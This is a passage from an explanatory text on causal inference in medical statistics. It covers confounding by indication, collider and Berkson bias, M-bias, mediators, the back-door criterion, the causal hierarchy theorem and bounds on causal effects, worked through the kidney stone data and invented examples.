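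A confounder needs a strong link to both treatment and outcome to produce a large gap. If stone size had shifted the choice of treatment by 5 percentage points instead of 52, A's gap would have been about half a percentage point. The gap depends on the relative difference in treatment rates, not the absolute one, because the formula divides by P(t). A treatment that doctors give to 2% of mild cases and 6% of severe ones has the same gap as one they give to 20% and 60%, if the outcomes are the same.

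The gap between the two probabilities is zero if every group is equally likely to receive the treatment, or if the outcome on that treatment is the same in every group. With three or more groups, it can also be zero because differences cancel. Suppose a third of patients are young, a third middle-aged and a third old. On a certain drug, 70% of the young recover, 90% of the middle-aged and 70% of the old. Doctors prescribe it to 20%, 50% and 80% of these groups, respectively. Age affects recovery, and the treated are older than the untreated, yet recovery is 76.7% among those who took the drug and would be 76.7% if everyone did. Compared with all patients, the treated include more old people and correspondingly fewer young people, but both groups recover at the same rate on the drug.

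The formula also suggests a way to handle many confounders at once. Ten yes-or-no variables define 1,024 groups, more than there were kidney patients, and most groups would have nobody on one treatment or the other. But Z affects the choice of treatment only through P(t | Z), the propensity score. If we group patients with the same score, P(t | Z) is constant within each group, so the covariance there is zero. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proved in 1983 that grouping by the score alone balances the variables that went into it. In practice researchers have to estimate the score with a statistical model, and Greenland and colleagues warn that when data are sparse there may be little power to test whether the model is correct.

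### What the observed difference contains

A comparison of two treatments involves two gaps. The difference in the hospital records equals the causal effect, plus the gap for A, minus the gap for B:

−4.6 = 5.4 − 5.3 − 4.7

When confounding shifts both conditional probabilities by the same amount, their difference still equals the causal effect. In an invented example by VanderWeele and Shpitser, 40% of treated people and 30% of untreated people have the outcome. If everyone were treated, 30% would have it, and if nobody were, 20% would. Each conditional probability overestimates the corresponding causal probability by 10 percentage points, but the difference within each pair is the same 10 points.

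Potential outcomes give another way of dividing up the observed difference, which separates two reasons why treated and untreated people may not be comparable. Continue to assume that stone size is the only confounder. The patients who had A would then have had a success rate of 73.2% on B, since most had large stones. Adding and subtracting this number gives

78.0 − 82.6 = (78.0 − 73.2) + (73.2 − 82.6)

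The first bracket, 4.8 points, is the effect on the treated, or how much A changed the outcome for the patients who had it. The second, −9.4 points, is the baseline difference, or how differently the two sets of patients would have done if all of them had had B. Greenland and colleagues define confounding as a nonzero baseline difference, and cite versions of this division from as early as 1928.

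To get from the effect on the treated to the average effect, we also need the effect on the patients who had B, which is 5.9 points. It is larger than 4.8 because A's advantage is greater for small stones (6.4 points) than for large ones (4.3 points). The average effect is a weighted mean of the two, so

observed difference = average effect + baseline difference + P(T=B) × (effect on A's patients − effect on B's patients)

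−4.6 = 5.4 − 9.4 − 0.6

The last term is small here, but it can be large. In the made-up drug example from Bareinboim and colleagues, survival was 42 points higher among patients who took the drug, while the average effect was −15 points. The baseline difference accounts for 28 points of this 57-point gap, because the patients who took the drug were mostly resistant to the disease and more likely to survive anyway. The other 29 points arise because the drug helps resistant patients, who made up most of those taking it, and harms the others.

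Whether a comparison is confounded depends on which group's treatment effect is being estimated. Greenland and colleagues observe that the same observed difference may be wrong for the effect on the treated, the effect on the untreated, both or neither. Under their definition, confounding also depends on the outcome. Without treatment, two groups of cancer patients might have different chances of living five years but the same chance of living ten. The comparison would then be confounded for five-year survival only.

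### Confounding by indication

Treatment A looks worse in the kidney stone records because doctors chose it for the patients with the worst prospects. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, meaning that the reason for giving a treatment (the "indication") is also a cause of the outcome. It tends to make treatments for serious illness look worse than they are. For example, people who have been in intensive care die more often than people who have not, because hospitals send the sickest patients there.

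The bias reverses if doctors reserve a treatment for patients strong enough to tolerate it. A demanding operation may then seem to prolong life because only fit patients undergo it.

Confounding by indication can arise without any mistake, and careful doctors can make it worse, because the covariance grows as they match treatment more closely to a patient's prospects. Bottou concludes from the counts split by stone size that reserving open surgery for the most serious cases was sensible. The success rates alone do not support that, since surgery's advantage is larger for small stones. The justification has to be surgery's complications and cost, which may not have been worth a 6-point higher success rate for small stones, where the other treatment already worked in 87% of cases.

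Doctors base treatment decisions on more than they write down. A doctor may see that a patient is frail or that a stone lies in an awkward place, but a table with two sizes of stone records neither. The two size groups are also coarse. If the "large" stones in patients who had A were larger than those in patients who had B, then dividing the patients in two removed only part of the bias, and A's true advantage is greater than 5.4 points. Greenland and colleagues call the bias that remains within a group residual confounding.

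The study also reports on a treatment that uses shock waves to break up the stone from outside the body. It succeeded in 301 of 328 patients (92%), the highest overall rate. This is also a conditional probability, so we would need to know which patients the doctors chose for shock waves before comparing it with the 83.3% for open surgery.

### If stone size is not the only confounder

Bottou names the availability of an experienced surgeon as a variable that could have influenced both the choice of treatment and the result. The published counts do not include it. The following invented figures add up to them exactly:

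| Stones and surgeon | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small, senior | 76 of 80 (95%) | 68 of 70 (97%) |
| Small, junior | 5 of 7 (71%) | 166 of 200 (83%) |
| Large, senior | 180 of 233 (77%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Large, junior | 12 of 30 (40%) | 38 of 60 (63%) |

B is now better in all four rows. Adjusting for both stone size and seniority gives 74.5% for A and 84.2% for B, so B would be better by almost 10 points. The real counts are therefore compatible with A being 5 points better or almost 10 points worse, depending on facts they don't include.

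This is a possibility, not an estimate, and it requires a strong confounder. In the invented figures, senior surgeons perform 89% of the A operations and 26% of the B operations, and for the same stone size and treatment their success rates are 14 to 37 percentage points higher than their junior colleagues'. Someone who knew the hospitals could judge whether such differences are credible.

*Simpson's Paradox and the implications for medical trials* (Fenton, Neil and Constantinou, 2019) shows that, however many variables a study records, it is possible to simulate results that favour a drug in every combination of those variables but go against it in every combination once one more variable is included. The paper presents this as a serious problem for randomised trials. The arithmetic is correct, but the reversal requires the added variable to be distributed differently among treated and untreated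 patients, which is unlikely in a large trial that assigns the drug at random.

The same problem arises for computer programs that learn from records. In *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings*, Lu, Schölkopf and Hernández-Lobato (2018) study programs that learn from rewards which actions to take. They describe confounding as the discrepancy between P(Y | T) and P(Y | do(T)). A program that ranked kidney stone treatments by the overall success rates in old records would choose B. Their program instead ranks actions by interventional probability, and tries to infer any unrecorded confounder from the recorded variables. It did better than standard methods on deliberately confounded simulated tasks. But they acknowledge that their method of fitting the model is not guaranteed to find the true one, so its success on real records would depend on assumptions about the hidden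 variable.

### What counts as a confounder

Julious and Mullee, writing about the kidney stones, said that confounding occurs when a third variable is strongly associated with both the exposure and the outcome. Charig (1995) quotes this definition in *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*, a letter replying to them. Stone size fits the definition, which was the usual one in statistics and epidemiology, often with the added requirements that the variable precede the treatment and be associated with the outcome among people on the same treatment.

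The definition refers only to associations, so it includes some variables that precede the treatment and are associated with both treatment and outcome but do not cause bias. Adjusting for them introduces bias where there was none. Greenland and colleagues give causal conditions instead. A confounder must be able to affect the outcome within treatment groups, and its distribution must differ between the groups compared. They add that these conditions are necessary but not sufficient when a variable has more than two levels. In the example of the young, middle-aged and old patients, age meets both conditions, but adjusting for it changes nothing.

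VanderWeele and Shpitser look for a definition of "confounder" that matches how researchers use the word. They require that adjusting for all the confounders removes the confounding, and that each confounder helps to remove it in at least some analysis. They test six definitions drawn from earlier writers, and only one meets both requirements.

One candidate definition of a confounder, a variable that every successful adjustment must include, is too narrow. Suppose a clerk writes each patient's stone size on a form and the doctor chooses the treatment from the form alone. Adjusting for either the stone size or what the form says removes the bias, so neither variable is required. By this definition there are no confounders, although the records are confounded.

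Another candidate definition counts as a confounder any variable that blocks a back-door path, which is a path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment. This definition can include variables that don't help remove bias. Suppose severity affects the outcome, and influences the treatment both directly and through the ward where the patient is placed, while the ward has no effect of its own on the outcome. The ward blocks one back-door path but leaves the other open. In a numerical example with this structure, the true effect is 25 points and the unadjusted difference is 26.7. Adjusting for the ward alone gives 26.9, which is slightly worse. Adjusting for severity gives 25 whether or not the analysis also includes the ward.

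Some researchers use a more practical test, and drop a variable if adjusting for it changes the estimate by less than 10%. The result can depend on how the effect is measured. Greenland and colleagues give an example in which a treatment raises the chance of an outcome from 60% to 80% in one half of the population and from 20% to 40% in the other half. Treated and untreated people are each divided equally between the halves, so there is no confounding, and the treatment raises the overall chance from 40% to 60%. The difference is 20 points in each half and overall. But the odds ratio, which divides the odds of the outcome with treatment by the odds without it, is 2.67 in each half and 2.25 overall. A researcher who applied the 10% rule to odds ratios would wrongly conclude that the variable dividing the population was a confounder. Epidemiologists call this property of the odds ratio noncollapsibility.

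Under the definition that passes both tests, a confounder is a variable that precedes the treatment and belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set of variables. A set is sufficient if adjusting for it removes the confounding, and minimal if it stops being sufficient when any part of it is left out. This definition is broader than "common cause of treatment and outcome". It includes both the stone size and the entry on the clerk's form, although the entry affects the outcome only through the treatment. VanderWeele and Shpitser use the term "surrogate confounder" for a variable that can reduce the bias but never helps to eliminate it. The pain each patient reported might be one, if larger stones hurt more and the doctors did not consider pain when choosing a treatment.

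Whether a variable is a confounder also depends on what the analysis already includes. Once a researcher has adjusted for stone size, the form no longer matters. Researchers usually cannot tell from observational data alone whether a variable meets the definition, because the definition refers to the outcomes people would have had on a treatment they did not receive.

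## Reverse causation, selection and mistaken adjustment

P(Y | T=t) and P(Y | do(T=t)) can differ even when treatment and outcome have no common cause, because the outcome may influence the treatment or the records may cover only part of the population. Even when the two agree, a researcher can misestimate the causal effect by adjusting for the wrong variable.

### When the outcome influences the treatment

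Pearl, Glymour and Jewell ask their students what is wrong with arguing that, because the number of firefighters rises with the number of fires, a town should cut firefighters to reduce fires. Invented figures for a similar case show how large the mistake can be. A fire brigade answers 1,000 calls, and 100 of the fires are already big when the call comes in. The dispatcher sends a large crew to 90 of the big fires and to 90 of the 900 small ones. Half of the fires with a large crew were already big (90 of 180), compared with 1% of those with a small crew (10 of 820).

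If the dispatcher sent a large crew to every call, 10% of the fires would still be big when the call came in, and the same would be true if every call got a small crew. Crew size therefore has no causal effect on how big the fire is at the time of the call. The observed share of big fires is 40 percentage points above that 10% among calls that got a large crew, and 9 points below it among calls that got a small one.

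The causal graph has a single arrow, from the outcome to the treatment, so the joint probability is P(y) × P(t | y). Setting the treatment strikes out the second factor and leaves

P(y | do(t)) = P(y)

This holds no matter how strong the association is. If the dispatcher judged every fire correctly, we could infer a fire's size exactly from the crew size, but the crew size would still have no effect on the fire's size.

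A large crew presumably limits a fire's later damage, but that damage needs its own variable. Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks*, note that using a separate variable for each point in time often removes a loop that a causal graph could not contain.

In the Framingham study of heart disease, the association between cholesterol and coronary heart disease depended on when cholesterol was measured. Sackett (1979), in *Bias in Analytic Research*, gives two estimates. Men whose cholesterol was in the top quarter at the first examination had 2.40 times the odds of developing the disease by the sixth. When researchers used cholesterol from the sixth examination, and compared 151 men who had the disease by then with 151 who did not, the odds ratio was only 1.16. The investigators suggested that patients had begun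 to watch their diet after falling ill. The difference between the estimates remained when they counted only men who survived to the sixth examination, so deaths did not explain it. If they were right about diet, the disease led men to lower their cholesterol, which hid most of the association between high cholesterol and later disease.

### Two diseases in one hospital

Suppose 10% of a town's 10,000 people have disease A, 10% have disease B, and the two are independent. Then 100 people have both, 900 have only A, 900 have only B, and 8,100 have neither. B is equally common among people with and without A. The hospital admits everyone who has either disease and nobody else, so it has 1,900 patients:

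| Patients | With B | Without B | Share with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| With A | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Without A | 900 | 0 | 100% |

Infecting all 1,900 patients with A would leave the number with B at 1,000, or 53%, and so would curing them all of A. A researcher with only the hospital's records might still conclude that A prevents B in nine cases out of ten.

Patients without A all have B because they would not be in the hospital otherwise. The graph is

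A → admission ← B

Hospital admission is a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it, and selecting on a collider makes its causes associated. *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?* (Ding and Miratrix, 2014) illustrates this with a lawn sprinkler on a timer. Whether the sprinkler has run is unrelated to the weather, but if the grass is wet on a sunny day, the sprinkler has probably run. Epidemiologists call the hospital version Berkson's bias, after Berkson's *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946).

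Admission multiplies each of the town's four counts by its own rate. The odds ratio among patients is therefore the odds ratio in the town times

(rate with both × rate with neither) / (rate with A only × rate with B only)

Suppose the hospital also admits 900 of the 8,100 people with neither disease, for other reasons such as injuries. The formula gives an odds ratio of 1/9, although the true value is 1. B now affects 50% of the patients without A, still far above 10%.

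Epidemiologists had cited Berkson for some thirty years before anyone measured the bias. Sackett reports a test using household interviews with 2,784 people. The odds ratio between respiratory disease and disease of the bones and joints was 1.06 in the whole sample, but 4.06 among the 257 people who had been in hospital in the previous six months. The difference arose because 29% of people with both conditions had been in hospital, compared with 7% to 10% of everyone else. The bias can also lower the odds ratio. For fatigue and allergic or metabolic disease, it was 1.89 in the whole sample and 0.37 among the hospital patients. Only five hospital patients had both conditions in the first comparison and one in the second, so chance may have contributed to the hospital figures, especially the 0.37.

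If admission depends on only one of the two diseases, the rates in the formula cancel and the odds ratio is correct. *Healthcare utilization is a collider* (Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical clinic that sees every patient with confirmed or suspected rheumatoid arthritis. Among people with gout, half of the clinic's patients have rheumatoid arthritis, compared with 1% of the population. The percentages are the same among people without gout, so the odds ratio is 1.0 in both the clinic and the population. Case-control studies rely on this property. They recruit people according to whether they have the outcome, which makes the conditional probabilities of the outcome wrong but need not bias the odds ratio.

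Weiskopf and colleagues focus mainly on electronic health records, which leave out people who never sought care. For example, a researcher might compare rich and poor patients to find out whether poverty causes gout. But people with gout need care more, and poor people have less access to it, so both variables influence who has a record. Adjustment cannot correct the resulting bias, because that would require the admission rates, which can't be calculated without data on people outside the system.

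Collider bias may also explain the "obesity paradox", which *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* gives as an example. Obese people die earlier on average, but among people with a chronic disease, those who are obese often seem to live longer than those who are not. Patients who are not obese are more likely to have fallen ill for some other reason, which may be more dangerous than obesity.

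### Adjusting for an effect of the treatment

Another example from Pearl, Glymour and Jewell reuses the kidney stone counts, but the treatment is now a drug and the rows group patients by blood pressure at the end of the study. The drug lowers blood pressure, which helps patients recover, but it is also toxic.

| Blood pressure | Drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 234 of 270 (87%) | 81 of 87 (93%) |
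| High | 55 of 80 (69%) | 192 of 263 (73%) |
| All | 289 of 350 (83%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |

The drug looks worse in each group and better overall, and here the overall row is correct. Nothing in this example influences who takes the drug, so the graph has no arrow into the treatment, and P(Y | do(T=t)) equals P(Y | T=t). The drug raises the recovery rate by 4.6 percentage points.

Blood pressure is a mediator, a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome. At the end of the study, it was low in 77% of the patients who took the drug and 25% of those who did not. Comparing patients with the same blood pressure removes the benefit of lowering it and leaves only the drug's toxic effect.

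Anyone who adjusted for blood pressure would get 77.9% recovery with the drug and 83.3% without it, and would conclude that the drug lowers recovery by 5.4 points. The adjustment formula weights each group by P(z), on the assumption that the treatment does not change z. Since this drug does, the correct weights are P(z | t):

P(recovery | do(drug)) = (0.771 × 0.867) + (0.229 × 0.688) = 0.826

This is the overall rate. If doctors had instead measured blood pressure beforehand and used it to decide who got the drug, it would be a confounder, and the correct analysis would use the separate rows.

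The separate rows may still help answer the different question of what the drug would do if something else held blood pressure constant. But if fitness affects both blood pressure and recovery, blood pressure is a collider between the drug and fitness. Among patients with the same blood pressure, those who took the drug will then differ in fitness from those who didn't.

### A collider that precedes the treatment

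The blood pressure example might suggest adjusting for everything that precedes the treatment and nothing that follows it. Ding and Miratrix say that many statisticians hold this view. Paul Rosenbaum, for example, wrote in 2002 that there is "no reason to avoid adjustment" for variables describing people before treatment. Pearl and others disagree.

A story from Pearl, Glymour and Jewell shows why. The day before a randomised trial, a nurse gives lollipops to some patients who seem depressed, mostly in the ward that is about to get the drug. With invented numbers, suppose each ward has 1,000 patients, half of them depressed, and the drug does nothing. In both wards, 80% of the non-depressed patients and 40% of the depressed patients recover. The nurse gives lollipops to 400 of the 500 depressed patients in the drug ward and 100 of the 500 in the placebo ward.

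| Patients | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Lollipop | 160 of 400 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| No lollipop | 440 of 600 (73%) | 560 of 900 (62%) |
| All | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |

The overall row correctly shows no effect. Adjusting for lollipops gives 65.0% with the drug and 56.7% with the placebo, a benefit of 8 points from a useless drug. Among patients without a lollipop, 17% of those in the drug ward are depressed, compared with 44% in the placebo ward. The graph is

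drug ← ward → lollipop ← depression → recovery

Epidemiologists call this M-bias because the diagram looks like the letter M when the ward and depression are drawn at the top. It has the same structure as Berkson's bias, except that the collider's causes are a cause of the treatment and a cause of the outcome, rather than the treatment and outcome themselves. *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) classifies both as conditioning on a common effect.

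Gorbach and colleagues give an extreme case in which the collider equals 1 when exactly one of two hidden coin tosses comes up heads. The treatment raises the chance of the outcome by 16 percentage points, but adjusting for the collider reduces the estimate to 6. (They print both figures with a minus sign, but their inputs give positive values.) They also describe a study of whether very premature birth affects a child's risk of type 1 diabetes. The study included only mothers without diabetes. Social position may influence both premature birth and the mother's diabetes, while her genes may influence both her diabetes and the child's. If so, the mother's diabetes is a collider, and the study selected on it by excluding mothers with diabetes.

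How much M-bias matters in practice is a separate question, and Ding and Miratrix argue that it usually matters little. They assume linear relationships, variables scaled to the same spread, and a treatment with no effect. Let a and b be the correlations of the first hidden cause with the treatment and the collider, and c and d those of the second hidden cause with the collider and the outcome. The bias from adjusting for the collider is then

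−abcd / (1 − (ab)²)

If all four correlations are 0.3, the bias from adjusting for the collider is −0.008. A confounder with correlations of 0.3 with treatment and outcome would create a bias of 0.09, about eleven times as large. The hidden causes are also unlikely to be exactly independent, since they often describe the same person. If they are correlated, the estimate is confounded whether or not the researcher adjusts, and adjusting for the collider may reduce the total bias. With all the correlations at 0.2, including the one between the hidden causes, adjusting leaves 71% of the unadjusted bias.

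When a doubtful variable precedes the treatment and has weak links to the other variables, this is a good argument for adjusting for it. The bias can be large when the links are strong, as in the coin-toss example. The argument also doesn't apply to hospital admission. The two diseases affect admission directly, so only two links connect them instead of four.

### Open and blocked paths

A path between two variables is any chain of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. A post on a blog at the University of California, Los Angeles, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice's *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), gives rules for deciding whether a path carries an association:

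1. With no adjustment, a path is open unless it contains a collider.
2. Adjusting for a variable on the path that is not a collider blocks the path.
3. Adjusting for a collider, or for any effect of a collider, stops the collider from blocking the path.

If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent given the variables adjusted for. Selecting cases by a variable counts as adjusting for it, so selecting by a common effect of two variables can open a path between them. This can happen in studies of health records. Weiskopf and colleagues give the example of researchers who accept a diagnosis of gout only if a joint fluid test confirms it. Rheumatologists do most of these tests, so the requirement mostly selects patients of rheumatology clinics. Both gout and rheumatoid arthritis bring people to these clinics.

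The back-door criterion uses these rules to say when adjustment works. As *The Effects of Interventions* defines the criterion, a set of variables Z meets it if

- no variable in Z is an effect of the treatment, direct or indirect, and
- Z blocks every back-door path (one that begins with an arrow into the treatment).

If Z meets the criterion, the adjustment formula with Z gives P(Y | do(T=t)). If the empty set meets it, the gap is zero. For the four examples:

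| Example | Graph | What to adjust for |
|---|---|---|
| Fire crews | crew ← fire size | Nothing works |
| Two diseases | A → admission ← B | Nothing needed; admission is an effect of A |
| Blood pressure | drug → blood pressure → recovery, and drug → recovery | Nothing needed; blood pressure is an effect of the drug |
| Lollipops | drug ← ward → lollipop ← depression → recovery | Nothing needed; depression is harmless; lollipops only together with depression |

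In the fire crew example, the back-door path is a single arrow from Y to T, so there is no variable on it to adjust for. Because the arrow runs from Y to T, setting T does not change Y, and P(Y | do(T=t)) = P(Y).

Sometimes it is necessary to adjust for a collider. *The Effects of Interventions* has a graph in which a variable is a confounder because it affects both treatment and outcome. The variable also has two causes, one that affects the treatment and one that affects the outcome. Adjusting for the variable blocks the paths on which it is a confounder but opens the path on which it is a collider, so the researcher must also adjust for at least one of its two causes.

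In 2011, VanderWeele and Shpitser proposed a simpler rule for researchers who cannot draw the whole causal graph. Under this rule, they adjust for the variables recorded before the treatment that cause the treatment, the outcome or both. The rule excludes the lollipops, which cause neither.

A set of variables that meets the criterion for one treatment may not meet it for another. Regression models still produce a coefficient for every variable, and published tables often present them all as effects. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* discusses this mistake, which Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland named the "Table 2 fallacy" in 2013. In a model of kidney stone operations that includes treatment and stone size, the coefficient for treatment may be a causal effect, but the coefficient for stone size is not the total effect of stone size, because it leaves out the part that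 works through the doctor's choice of treatment.

### Odds ratios that change without confounding

Adjustment can also change an odds ratio even when there is no confounding and it opens no path. In the example from Greenland and colleagues, the treatment raised the chance of the outcome by 20 percentage points in each half of the population and overall, but the odds ratio was 2.67 in each half and 2.25 overall.

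The overall probability is the average of the probabilities in the two halves, so the overall difference is also the average of the two differences. Odds do not average this way, because p / (1 − p) rises more and more steeply as p approaches 1. With treatment, the probabilities in the two halves are 80% and 40%, so the odds are 4 and 0.67, which average 2.33. But the average probability is 60%, which gives odds of 1.5. As a result, the odds ratio for a mixed population is closer to 1 than the odds ratio its groups share. This is called non-collapsibility, and it is not a bias. Both odds ratios are correct, 2.67 for the effect within each half and 2.25 for the effect on the whole population.

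When the outcome is rare, odds and probabilities are almost equal, so the odds ratio within each half and the overall odds ratio nearly match. If the chances of the outcome without treatment were 1% in one half and 0.1% in the other, an odds ratio of 2.67 in each half would give an overall odds ratio of 2.65.

Non-collapsibility and confounding can occur in the same table. In Simpson's figures from 1951, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox*, the odds ratio for recovery is 1.2 among men, 1.2 among women and 1.0 overall. Women were more likely to get the treatment (27 of 32, compared with 13 of 20 men) and less likely to recover. If sex is the only confounder, adjusting for it gives recovery rates of 51.0% with the treatment and 46.6% without, and an odds ratio of 1.19. Confounding then accounts for the difference between 1.0 and 1.19, and non-collapsibility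 for the remaining difference between 1.19 and 1.2.

### Very large datasets

Databases of health records now cover millions of people and hundreds of variables. Yoo and Ioannidis (2026), in *Addressing threats to validity in large dataset research*, warn that such data can give "precision without validity". With more variables, researchers can adjust for more confounders, but they can also adjust for more mediators and colliders by mistake. Many analysts use automatic methods that select variables by how well they predict the outcome or the treatment. These methods would readily select blood pressure at the end of the drug study, because it predicts both.

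In one simulation, the true effect is 2.05 and the unadjusted estimate is 2.8. Adjusting for the main confounder lowers the estimate to about 2.4. Adding four more variables hardly changes it and makes it less precise. In another simulation, ten sites, such as hospitals, have 500 people each and the same true effect of 0.40, but a hidden confounder works differently at each site. The estimated effect at some sites is in the opposite direction, and the pooled estimate moves further from 0.40 as the sites become less alike.

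These simulations include confounding but no mediator or collider. More records would not remove the bias from adjusting for a mediator or collider either. In a lollipop trial with two million patients, adjusting for lollipops would still make the useless drug appear to have a benefit of 8 points.

Yoo and Ioannidis recommend using a causal graph to choose which variables to adjust for, and comparing estimates from small, plausible and large sets of variables. They accept that several graphs may be defensible. For some databases, they say, nobody can draw a reliable graph, and they advise researchers to acknowledge that they cannot answer the question with those data.

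## What observation can and cannot show about intervention

Two causal models can produce the same data but predict different results for an intervention. In the copying model, T is a fair coin toss (1 for heads, 0 for tails) and Y copies T. In the hidden-coin model, T and Y both copy a fair coin that nobody records. In either model, T and Y are both 1 in half of all cases and both 0 in the other half, so P(Y=1 | T=1) is 1. If someone sets T to 1 in every case, Y is always 1 in the copying model, so P(Y=1 | do(T=1)) is 1. In the hidden-coin model, Y still copies the coin, so P(Y=1 | do(T=1)) is 0.5.

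*A Cubical Formalisation of Topos Causal Models* (Sargsyan, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that the two probabilities differ in the hidden-coin model, even if the coin is biased. If the coin lands heads with probability p, P(Y=1 | do(T=1)) is p, while P(Y=1 | T=1) is still 1.

The absence of an association can mislead as well. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, half the patients who take a treatment recover, and so do half of those who don't take it. A treatment that does nothing could produce these data, but so could one that helps some patients. Suppose a quarter of all patients would recover only with the treatment and never take it, and another quarter take it and never recover. The other half recover either way, and half of them take it. Treating everyone would then raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

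### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that every causal model has a rival of this kind. They sort questions into three layers: observational, such as P(Y | T=t); interventional, such as P(Y | do(T=t)); and counterfactual, such as whether a patient who died untreated would have survived with a drug. A higher layer "collapses" to a lower one for a given model if every model with the same lower-layer probabilities also has the same higher-layer ones. If the interventional layer collapsed to the observational one, anyone with enough observational data could work out the result of any intervention.

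According to the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, the layers almost never collapse. Here "almost never" means that if a model is drawn at random from any distribution that spreads its probability smoothly over all the models with the same observed variables, the probability that any layer collapses is zero. Models with a collapsed layer do exist, but drawing one is like hitting a line of zero width on a dartboard with an infinitely fine dart.

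The copying model is one of the exceptions. An experiment on it would show that Y always equals the value T is set to, which also answers every counterfactual question. For example, anyone with T=1 and Y=1 would have had Y=0 if T had been 0.

The exceptions all concern the step from experiments to counterfactuals, and there are none for the step from observation to intervention. For example, a model with one hidden variable can reproduce the clerk's tally of ice cream sales and crime exactly. The variable has four possible values, with probabilities of 26%, 24%, 14% and 36%, and each value fixes both the day's sales and the day's crime. Neither sales nor crime affects the other in this model, so the tally would be compatible with no effect even if ice cream did cause crime. When the observed variables are unrelated, a model in which one affects the other can also fit the data, as in the example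 of the treatment that half the patients take.

The information missing from the observational distribution can be substantial. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) presents a family of models in which a description of fixed length is enough to answer every observational question, but the number of bits needed to answer the interventional ones grows with the square of the number of variables.

The theorem does not imply that P(Y | T=t) and P(Y | do(T=t)) differ in any particular case. They are equal in the copying model, but the data alone cannot show that they are. The theorem also does not rule out learning about interventions from observational data combined with assumptions, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result.

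The extra knowledge can be as ordinary as knowing which event came first. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (Sood and Shah, 2026) gives an example in which a person has a 50% chance of being sick today, and visits the doctor tomorrow with probability 80% if sick and 20% if not. A graph with an arrow from sickness to the visit fits the data, and so does one with the arrow reversed. If someone pays the person $100 to go, the reversed graph implies an 80% chance that the person is sick, when the right answer is 50%. Knowing that the sickness came first is enough to reject the reversed graph. Time order does not distinguish the copying model from the hidden-coin model, because T can come before Y in both.

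In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) mention a known result that observational data can reveal the entire model under stronger assumptions, namely that there are no hidden common causes, all relationships are linear and the noise is not normally distributed. They also prove a second version of the hierarchy theorem, for the step from experiments to counterfactuals, and conclude that no data could verify an assumption strong enough to justify that step in general. Data can still refute some causal assumptions. For example, if a graph implies that two variables are independent given a third, and a large sample shows that they are not, the graph is wrong.

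### Limits that hold without assumptions

Even without causal assumptions, the data rule out some answers. In the London hospital records, 350 patients had open surgery (treatment A) for kidney stones and 273 of them recovered. The other 350 had treatment B, and nobody knows how they would have done with A. If A would have failed for all of them, the success rate with everyone on A would be 273 in 700, or 39%. If A would have worked for all of them, it would be 623 in 700, or 89%. In general,

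P(y, t) ≤ P(y | do(t)) ≤ P(y, t) + 1 − P(t)

where P(y, t) is the share of all cases with both treatment t and outcome y. *Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence* (2023) credits these bounds to Charles Manski and James Robins, and notes that they hold whatever the causal structure. The interval is as wide as the share of people who did not receive t. If 95% of the patients had received A, the interval for A would be only 5 points wide, but the one for B would be 95 points wide.

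For the copying and hidden-coin models, the bounds on P(Y=1 | do(T=1)) are 0.5 and 1. The probability is 0.5 in the hidden-coin model and 1 in the copying model, so the data alone cannot narrow the interval.

The bounds for treatment B are 41% and 91%. Together with the bounds for A, they imply that the effect of choosing A over B is between −52 and +48 percentage points. At the upper end, all 273 patients who recovered with A would have failed with B, and all 61 who failed with B would have recovered with A. At the lower end, all 77 patients who failed with A would have recovered with B, and all 289 who recovered with B would have failed with A. The interval contains both the adjusted estimate, in which A is 5.4 points better, and the result from the invented figures on surgeons, in which A is almost 10 points worse.

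For outcomes between 0 and 1, this interval for the effect is always 100 points wide and includes zero, as *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) notes. Without assumptions, observational data on a treatment and an outcome therefore can't show whether the treatment helps or harms. The true value can also be close to one of the bounds. In the made-up drug example from Bareinboim and colleagues, the bounds on survival if everyone took the drug are 21.5% and 92.5%, and the true figure is 25%.

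Assumptions narrow the interval, sometimes by assuming much of the answer. If we knew that A works for every patient for whom B works, the success rate with everyone on A would be at least 80%, the overall rate under the mixture of A and B. The effect would then lie between 0 and +48 points, but the assumption already rules out a negative effect.

Computers can now combine such assumptions. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (Bellot, 2026) treats the problem as a linear program. With a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, there are eight unknown probabilities, one for each combination of T, Y(0) and Y(1), and the data fix four sums of them. A solver finds the largest and smallest interventional probabilities consistent with these sums. In data on job training, adding the assumption that training never causes anyone to be unemployed gives an interval of 56% to 86% for employment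 if everyone were trained.

### What randomisation adds

In a randomised trial, researchers know what determines each participant's treatment. If a coin toss decides it, T depends only on the coin. The trial therefore already has the graph that surgery would produce, with no arrow into T from any cause of the outcome, and P(Y | T=t) in the trial equals P(Y | do(T=t)). In terms of potential outcomes, the people who get t are a random draw from all the participants, so the share of them with a good Y(t) matches the share among all participants, apart from chance differences.

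An experiment quickly distinguishes the copying model from the hidden-coin model. If someone sets T by tossing a new coin, Y matches T every time in the copying model and about half the time in the hidden-coin model. The chance of ten matches in a row in the hidden-coin model is 1 in 1,024.

*The Effects of Interventions* points out that drug trials run into trouble when participants drop out, fail to take their medication or misreport what they took. The coin decides which treatment people are *assigned*, and they may take another. Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 people to a drug and 1,000 to no drug, and the participants are of three types:

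| Type of participant | Share | Recover if assigned the drug | Recover if not assigned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the drug only if assigned it | 60% | 60% | 50% |
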